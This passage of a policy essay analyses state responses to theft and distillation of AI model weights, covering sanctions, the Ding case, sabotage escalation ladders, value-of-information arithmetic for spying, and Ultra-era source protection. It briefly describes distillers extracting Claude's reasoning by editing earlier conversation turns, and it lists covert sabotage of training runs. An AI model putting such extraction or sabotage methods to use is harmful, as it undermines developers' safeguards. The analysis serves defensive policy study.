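Sanctions would also be less useful against a theft of weights, because they work best when the target can end them by changing its behaviour. A company can stop distilling, and the developer's logs may show that it has. But if a state promised to delete a stolen model, outsiders couldn't tell whether it had kept a copy, so the realistic aim of sanctions would be to discourage further thefts.

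The case of Linwei Ding, who took Google's AI files, shows how long it can take to punish a theft. Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material between May 2022 and April 2023, and the FBI arrested him in March 2024, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). Washington sanctioned his Chinese start-up and four entities linked to one of its investors on 19 October 2026, three and a half years after the last upload. Investigators had a named suspect living in the United States and Google's records of what he had taken. A theft by unknown hackers would probably take longer to punish.

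A judge also overturned part of the verdict against Ding, dismissing the economic espionage charges on which a jury had convicted him in January 2026, and sentenced him to 12 months in prison, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal. To prove economic espionage rather than ordinary trade-secret theft, prosecutors have to show that the defendant intended to benefit a foreign government. Evidence that somebody stole a model may therefore not show that he stole it for a state.

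### What Washington did about distillation in 2026

The US government often alleged distillation in 2026 but rarely punished it. In April a House committee unanimously approved a bill to identify, punish and deter the practice, and the next day the White House promised to hold foreign distillers accountable. By late July, China was publicly objecting to a threat of sanctions, as China Daily's *US warned over AI sanctions threat* (2026) reported.

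But *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) found in mid-October that no company had been added to the Entity List for distillation. Some of the practical countermeasures came from AI developers such as Anthropic, which stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation. Such edits had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning.

Several government actions from the same months look like punishments for distillation but have other official grounds.

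| Action | Official reason | Would it hinder a stolen copy? |
|---|---|---|
| Order to remove DeepSeek from civilian agencies, dated 24 July and published 20 October | Risk to sensitive information | No |
| Sanctions over the Google files, 19 October | Theft of trade secrets | No |
| Limits on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies, November | Keeping advanced computing from China | Barely |

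The Department of Homeland Security's DeepSeek order also covers other companies' products that use DeepSeek's technology, but it exempts national security systems (Bot Mutiny, *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI*, 2026). *Washington bans DeepSeek from government agencies* (Gonzalez, 2026) mentions the distillation accusations alongside the ban, but the government's stated reason was the risk to sensitive information (EconoTimes, *DHS Orders DeepSeek Removal From Federal Civilian Agency Systems*, 2026). The order also came more than six weeks before the September advisory.

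Congress may soon tighten chip controls further. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to add three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, according to Faisal (2026), *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Governments can impose chip controls quickly because they require no evidence about any particular model. That also makes them a clumsy punishment, since they affect Chinese companies that have distilled nothing.

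### How China answered

China's government denies wrongdoing and has made vague threats to retaliate. The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures after the September advisory, but *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, does not specify them. According to the article, nearly 200 American start-ups had asked Washington not to cut off their access to Chinese open-weight models.

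On 20 October the ministry objected to both the DeepSeek order and the sanctions over Google's files. It called the order an abuse of national security and asked Washington to make good use of the two countries' AI dialogue, according to Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026). In July, Beijing had already denounced the proposed chip bills as a threat to global supply chains, according to Chow's *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (2026).

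According to Just Security, China's most powerful option is to restrict exports of critical minerals, because the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. American officials would have to consider that risk before accusing China of stealing weights, especially if the proof came from a source they could not reveal. Allies asked to share the cost of a trade dispute would want to see the evidence.

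### Can the threat of sabotage keep rivals in check?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states will deter one another by threatening to sabotage dangerous AI projects. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think states would rather sabotage a rival's project than wait for it to produce superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, because the rival could use it to dominate them or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

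They present this as the situation states are already in, though they also advise states to develop more cyberattacks for this purpose. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also says it may be the default, and adds that the threat alone could deter states from provocative projects.

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a series of increasingly serious steps. The first two columns below follow their account, and the third adds what an attacker would need to know to take each step.

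| Step | Example | What the attacker has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Reading a developer's internal messages | Whose messages matter |
| Covert sabotage | Stealing weights or quietly spoiling a training run | How the project's systems work and how to get in |
| Open cyberattack | Disabling a data centre's cooling or power | Which building houses the project |
| Physical attack | Bombing the data centre or its power plant | The same, and who else depends on it |
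| Wider conflict | Attacking many data centres or threatening other assets | What the rival would give up AI to protect |

The main objection is that states may not have intelligence this good. Hendrycks and colleagues write that a single unknown flaw in the iPhone or in Slack, an office messaging service, would be enough to spy on most companies' AI projects. That may be true of commercial developers, but a military laboratory on a closed network would not be exposed through Slack. They also list surveillance of rival AI projects among the "wicked problems", open-ended problems that no technical fix will settle. They propose more openness, including inspections by AI systems that would report only whether a site follows the rules, but a state hiding a stolen model would have good reason to refuse.

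Another problem with secret sabotage is that it can deter a rival only if the rival knows it was attacked, and a rival that knows may retaliate. Training runs often go wrong by themselves, and Hendrycks and colleagues point out that this gives cover to attackers. But a rival that blames its own software learns nothing about the risk of continuing.

The proposal also suits large training projects better than stolen models. Damaging one large training site can delay a project significantly, but each copy of a stolen model needs only a few dozen chips. If there are ten copies and the attacker has a 90% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all ten is about 35%. An attack on a large data centre could still interrupt work that needs thousands of copies, but the state could restart that work elsewhere from a backup.

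### A fictional theft

In "AI 2027", a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, Chinese spies steal the weights of an advanced American model early in 2027. A monitoring program detects the unusual transfer, the model's developer tells the White House, and the president authorises cyberattacks to sabotage the Chinese AI project. The attacks do little damage because China has already disconnected its main AI data centres from outside networks.

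The story is fiction, so it is not evidence that such a theft is likely or that sabotage would fail. It is useful because the Americans in it know nearly everything that real defenders might not. They learn of the theft at once and know which model was stolen, who took it and roughly where it will run, but they still cannot reach the stolen copy. To be able to sabotage a stolen copy, a government would probably need access to the rival's networks before the theft, and it could lose that access whenever the rival replaces its equipment.

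## When is the knowledge worth what it costs?

A government can spend years getting into a rival's networks and then do exactly what it would have done anyway. Decision theorists judge such efforts by the value of information, which is how much a decision-maker's expected result improves because a finding can change the decision. Ronald Howard's 1966 paper *Information Value Theory* explained the idea. If no possible finding would change the decision, the information is worth nothing for that decision, however secret it is.

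Counted in losses, the formula is:

V = min E[L(a)] − E[min E[L(a) | s]]

Here a is the choice, L(a) is the resulting loss, s is the finding, and E means an average weighted by probability. The first term is the expected loss from the best choice without the finding. The second is the expected loss when the decision-maker chooses after receiving the finding.

### A worked case

Suppose a government is considering emergency hardening, a rush to fix the systems that a stolen model could help attack. In this invented example, hardening costs 10. If the rival has the model's weights, its attacks will cost 100 without hardening and 40 with it.

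| | Rival holds the weights | Rival does not |
|---|---|---|
| Harden | 10 + 40 = 50 | 10 |
| Do nothing | 100 | 0 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds the weights, the expected loss is 10 + 40p from hardening and 100p from doing nothing. Hardening is therefore better when p is above one in six.

If there is a 20% chance that the rival has the weights, hardening has an expected loss of 18 and doing nothing has an expected loss of 20, so the government should harden. If it knew whether the rival had the weights, it would harden only when the rival did, and its expected loss would be 0.2 × 50 = 10. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 18 − 10 = 8.

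A real source makes mistakes. Suppose one detects 60% of thefts but also raises a false alarm in 10% of cases without a theft. An alarm raises the probability of theft from 20% to 60%, and the government hardens. If there is no alarm, the probability falls to 10%, and the government does nothing. The expected loss is the sum of four parts:

- Theft with an alarm: 0.12 × 50 = 6
- No theft, but an alarm: 0.08 × 10 = 0.8
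- Theft without an alarm: 0.08 × 100 = 8
- No theft and no alarm: 0.72 × 0 = 0

The total is 14.8, so the source is worth 18 − 14.8 = 3.2. But if the starting probability is 60%, the source is worth nothing, because its silence would lower the probability only to 40% and the government would harden anyway.

| Starting probability of theft | Best choice without news | Its expected loss | Value of perfect knowledge | Value of this source |
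|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Do nothing | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 5% | Do nothing | 5 | 2.5 | 0.55 |
| 10% | Do nothing | 10 | 5 | 2.1 |
| 20% | Harden | 18 | 8 | 3.2 |
| 30% | Harden | 22 | 7 | 0.3 |
| 60% | Harden | 34 | 4 | 0 |

This source is useful only if the starting probability is between about 3% and 31%. It is most valuable at one in six, where the government has no reason to prefer one choice over the other. Officials are likely to spend most on spying when they are most worried, but by then they may already know enough to decide.

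The same reasoning can help agencies choose what to look for. In *A Value for Information*, a paper the CIA later declassified, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles or the exact number of Soviet interceptors meant to stop American missiles. He wanted such comparisons to guide which collection systems the government bought and how it used them.

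The government might want to know which version of a model the rival has stolen. Suppose it is sure of the theft but thinks there is an even chance that the thief got only last year's release. Attacks with that older model would cost 15 without hardening and 6 with it, so hardening would save 9, which is 1 less than its price. Learning the version could therefore change the decision, but it would be worth only 0.5, because there is only an even chance that it would avoid that loss of 1.

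### Assume the theft, or look for proof?

Some people argue that defenders should simply assume that rival states have the weights. Developers may be unable to stop the most capable attackers, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* also warns, and proof of theft may come after the rival has done most of the damage.

To include that delay in the worked case, suppose the source reports so late that hardening after an alarm reduces the damage only from 100 to 70. At a starting probability of 20%, the expected loss is now 18.4 if the government waits for the source and 18 if it hardens at once. The government should therefore not wait, even though the source is as accurate as before.

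A developer should not treat the theft of its next model as inevitable. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, Brundage argues that protecting AI from sophisticated state attackers is sometimes worth the effort, and that the weights are a good thing to protect. He agrees that the task is very hard, since an attacker needs to succeed only once, but he disagrees with people who think it is impossible or would slow research too much. A developer that stopped guarding its models because it expected them all to leak would bring about the leaks it expected.

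Others argue that a government needs evidence before it does anything costly, targeted or hostile. If sanctions would bring a benefit of 30 when the accused state has the weights and do 60 of harm when it does not, they make sense only if the probability that it has them is above two in three. The table shows what the same source is worth for each decision.

| Starting probability of theft | Value for the hardening decision | Value for the sanctions decision |
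|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.2 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 8.4 |

If a government puts the probability of a theft at 20%, an alarm from its spies would raise that only to 60%, which is too low for sanctions. If it starts at 60%, an alarm would raise the probability to 90%, high enough to impose them. So a government that already suspects a theft strongly enough to harden its defenses may still have good reason to pay for spies.

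On this reasoning, defenders should assume a theft when they decide on cheap, general precautions, and look for proof before they punish anyone. It is less clear how much emergency hardening they should do without proof, because nobody knows how well it would work. If hardening reduced the damage only from 100 to 80, it would make sense only when the probability of theft was above 50%. At a starting probability of 60%, the intelligence source would then be worth 1.2 instead of nothing. Organisations that permanently assume theft should improve their routine maintenance rather than repeat emergency hardening every year, because they cannot work in emergency conditions forever.

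### Which decisions can knowledge change?

| Decision | A finding that could change it | What the finding would leave unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Timing: when to begin emergency work | The rival got the copy running last week | Routine security work |
| Targets: whom to protect first | A unit that attacks power companies has access | The need to fix flaws in widely used software |
| Escalation: whether to accuse, punish or sabotage | Evidence of which state has the copy and where it runs | The rival's ability to keep a backup |
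| Release: who gets the developer's own model, and when | The rival has a model that the developer is still holding back | The danger of giving that model to everyone |

This intelligence could change the decision to release a model more than any other decision. A developer might be holding back a model because it is too good at finding software flaws. If a rival state already has the weights, the delay no longer protects anyone from that state, and it keeps the model from people who could use it for defence. The developer then has a stronger case for giving vetted defenders access.

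Learning that a rival has stolen a model does not strengthen the case for publishing its weights. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that if a model could help someone build weapons of mass destruction, publishing it might be far worse than losing it to a rival superpower. Terrorists could then use it too, and nobody could withdraw it.

A finding can also be important without settling a decision. Lee notes that opponents of a voluntary slowdown in AI development worry about its effect on competition with China. If China had the best American model, opponents could argue that America had no lead to give up. Supporters could reply that racing to build a better model makes little sense if China will steal that one too.

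Knowledge is also worth little to a government that can't act on it. *The influence of ULTRA in the Second World War* (Hinsley, 1992) gives two examples. During the Norwegian campaign of 1940, British codebreakers read many German messages, but Britain lacked the secure procedures and expertise to use them. In May 1941 the defenders of Crete knew the full German plan of attack and inflicted heavy losses, but they still lost the island.

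### What collection costs

The most obvious cost is money. Public figures for this kind of work are hard to find, but Brundage mentions that Stuxnet, the malicious program that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, reportedly cost around a billion dollars. Spying on a closed laboratory might require similar access, though not the ability to break its machines. If hardening in the worked case costs $1 billion and the starting probability is 20%, the source is worth $320 million and perfect knowledge would be worth $800 million. A billion-dollar operation would therefore have to help with other decisions to justify its cost.

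Skilled people may be harder to find than money. An analyst who reads Chinese and understands how companies run large models could also work on hacking groups, chip smuggling or military AI, so assigning one to stolen models means giving up whatever they would have found there. Governments can regret moving such people, as McMaster told Congress about the shift to counterterrorism after September 11.

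Spying can also start a crisis if the rival discovers it. A rival that finds foreign software in its data centre may not be able to tell whether it is there to copy messages or to switch off the cooling. The rival is especially likely to fear sabotage if the other state has threatened it. Suppose the source in the worked case has a 10% chance of causing a confrontation that does harm valued at 40. The expected harm is 4, more than the source is worth for the hardening decision. Reading tenders and buying satellite photographs are much safer, so it makes sense to try those first and then see whether the answer spying would give still matters.

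A mistaken accusation can hurt people who had nothing to do with a theft, as the investigation of Wen Ho Lee did. It can also weaken deterrence, because a state sanctioned for a theft it did not commit has less reason to refrain from a real one. Other governments may also not believe the accuser when it later makes a correct accusation.

Finally, using the information can expose its source. Suppose a source is expected to provide 15 units of value over the next few years, and acting on one report has a 30% chance of exposing it. The expected loss is 4.5 units, so the government should act only if it gains more than that. This calculation doesn't include the harm to a human source, who may go to prison or die if exposed.

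### How the Allies protected Ultra

Ultra was the Allied codename for intelligence from the enemy's best ciphers, including those of the German Enigma machine. According to Hinsley, who worked on Ultra during the war, the British used it in the second half of 1941 to send convoys around German submarines, which saved an estimated 350 ships. When the submarines returned to the North Atlantic in autumn 1942, they were using a new key, and Allied losses rose enormously until the codebreakers broke it in December.

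The US War Department's *Security Regulations for Special Intelligence* (1944) set out rules agreed with Britain for the Pacific and Asia. Under these rules, a brief tactical gain did not justify any risk to the source. Commanders had to disguise the reason for every action based on Ultra. If Ultra revealed a ship or a target on land, they could not attack it until they had arranged reconnaissance or some other cover. Orders to lower units could not give the exact time or place of an enemy operation.

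Taken literally, the last rule would have forbidden almost every use of Ultra, since any success might make an enemy suspicious. In practice, the Allies accepted some risk and relied on good cover. *Churchill and Intelligence* (Gilbert, 2011) describes how, in November 1941, the British used routes supplied by Ultra to sink two convoys carrying fuel and supplies to Rommel's army in North Africa. When Churchill worried that a naval signal from Malta had revealed too much, the head of MI6 assured him that the signal reported only what an aircraft had seen.

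The cover stories did not always remove suspicion. On 6 March 1943 Rommel attacked at Medenine in Tunisia, where the British had used Ultra to prepare. The British lost no tanks, while the Germans left 52 on the battlefield. Three days later, decrypts showed that the Germans had become suspicious of how much the British knew, though they still did not suspect their cipher machine. Gilbert does not say that Medenine caused this suspicion, but such a one-sided battle probably contributed to it.

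At sea, the Germans thought the Allies had invented better long-range detection equipment, according to *US and UK Policies and Practices in the Dissemination of COMINT*, a review by USCIB, the American board that supervised codebreaking.

A government could use similar cover for a stolen model. Suppose an intercept reveals that the rival's copy has found a flaw in a widely used router. If the manufacturer fixes only that flaw right away, the rival may guess why. The model's developer could instead have its own copy search the router's software and report every flaw it finds. The fix would have an innocent explanation, and the manufacturer would not need to know about the intercept. But attackers could use the flaw while the developer searched, so officials would have to decide how long they could wait.

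### When secrecy makes knowledge useless

Early in the war, the British disguised decrypts as reports from secret agents. USCIB writes that some readers guessed the truth, while others were fooled but threw the reports away as the work of "untrustworthy scoundrels", so the information did them no good.

American commanders had a similar problem later in the war with the French army that fought beside them. They used Ultra to estimate the strength of the opposing German forces but could not tell the French how they knew. They estimated that the German forces were about a quarter the size of the French army, while the French thought they were four times its size. The French protested for about six months before they began to trust the American figures. A developer or an ally warned about a stolen model without being shown any evidence could be just as hard to persuade.

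American secrecy before Pearl Harbor had more serious consequences. The congressional inquiry into the attack concluded that officials had treated breaking Japanese codes as more important than what the messages contained. As a result, many policymakers in Washington did not get information they needed. The committee thought that careful paraphrasing could have protected the source.

### The Coventry legend

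A popular but false story says that Churchill learned from Ultra that German bombers would attack Coventry on 14 November 1940, but let the city burn to protect the secret. McIver (2002), in *Myth*, traces the story to three books, the first by F. W. Winterbotham, a former air force officer.

Gilbert (2008), Churchill's official biographer, reconstructed what happened from government archives and diaries. Decrypts had revealed plans for a huge raid called Moonlight Sonata, but not its target. Another decrypt mentioned a raid on Coventry, Wolverhampton and Birmingham, but did not link it to Moonlight Sonata. Churchill expected the bombers over London. He had just set off for a weekend in the country when he read the latest intelligence, so he turned back and spent much of the night waiting on the Air Ministry roof.

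The best clue came from a German prisoner, who told his room mate that the Germans would attack Coventry and Birmingham, according to an Air Staff note in The National Archives' *"Moonlight Sonata" and Operation "Cold Water"*. Analysts doubted him because newer information pointed to London. They made the common mistake of giving a correct report too little weight, rather than deliberately sacrificing a city.

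The British did try to defend Coventry. The Air Staff had ordered countermeasures at three that morning, including jamming the radio beams that guided German bombers. Once those beams revealed the target, the air force sent eight bombers to attack German airfields and kept fighters over the city. Fire engines came from a wide area. The raid still killed 507 civilians. Hinsley goes further than Gilbert and says there is no substance to claims that Ultra was of any use during the Blitz.

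### Does revealing the knowledge deter the rival?

A government that reveals a theft may deter the next one, but it also tells the rival what to hide. The public record on distillation suggests that exposure alone does not deter much. Anthropic named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax in February 2026, yet the campaign it attributes to Alibaba began in April. This is only a weak test of deterrence, because Washington had punished nobody for distillation, and a company that expected only bad publicity might reasonably have carried on.

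The details in a public accusation can also help the accused. A company named in the September advisory can compare the models it lists with the company's own records. If the company also copied answers from a model that isn't listed, it may conclude that the Americans did not notice. The agencies could have left that model out on purpose, but the company would still learn from the models that are listed which of its campaigns were no longer secret.

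Revealing a theft of weights will not get the copy back, but it may lead the state that stole them to hide the copy, which makes it less useful. A state that fears discovery may keep the model away from ordinary government offices, commercial laboratories and anyone who might talk about it. Exposure does some good if it leaves ten people with access instead of 10,000.

A developer can try to deter theft by announcing that its models contain hidden marks, without describing the marks. A thief would then have to spend time looking for them and could never be sure of having removed them all. The announcement would not endanger a human source or an intercept.

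After a theft, a private warning to the rival government may work better than a public accusation. It lets the rival back down without admitting anything, and it does not tell other thieves what the defenders can see. But the warning has to contain something specific, or the rival may take it for a bluff. The more specific the detail, the fewer people could have leaked it. If only five engineers know the copy's codename, a diplomat who mentions it narrows the rival's search for the leak to those five.
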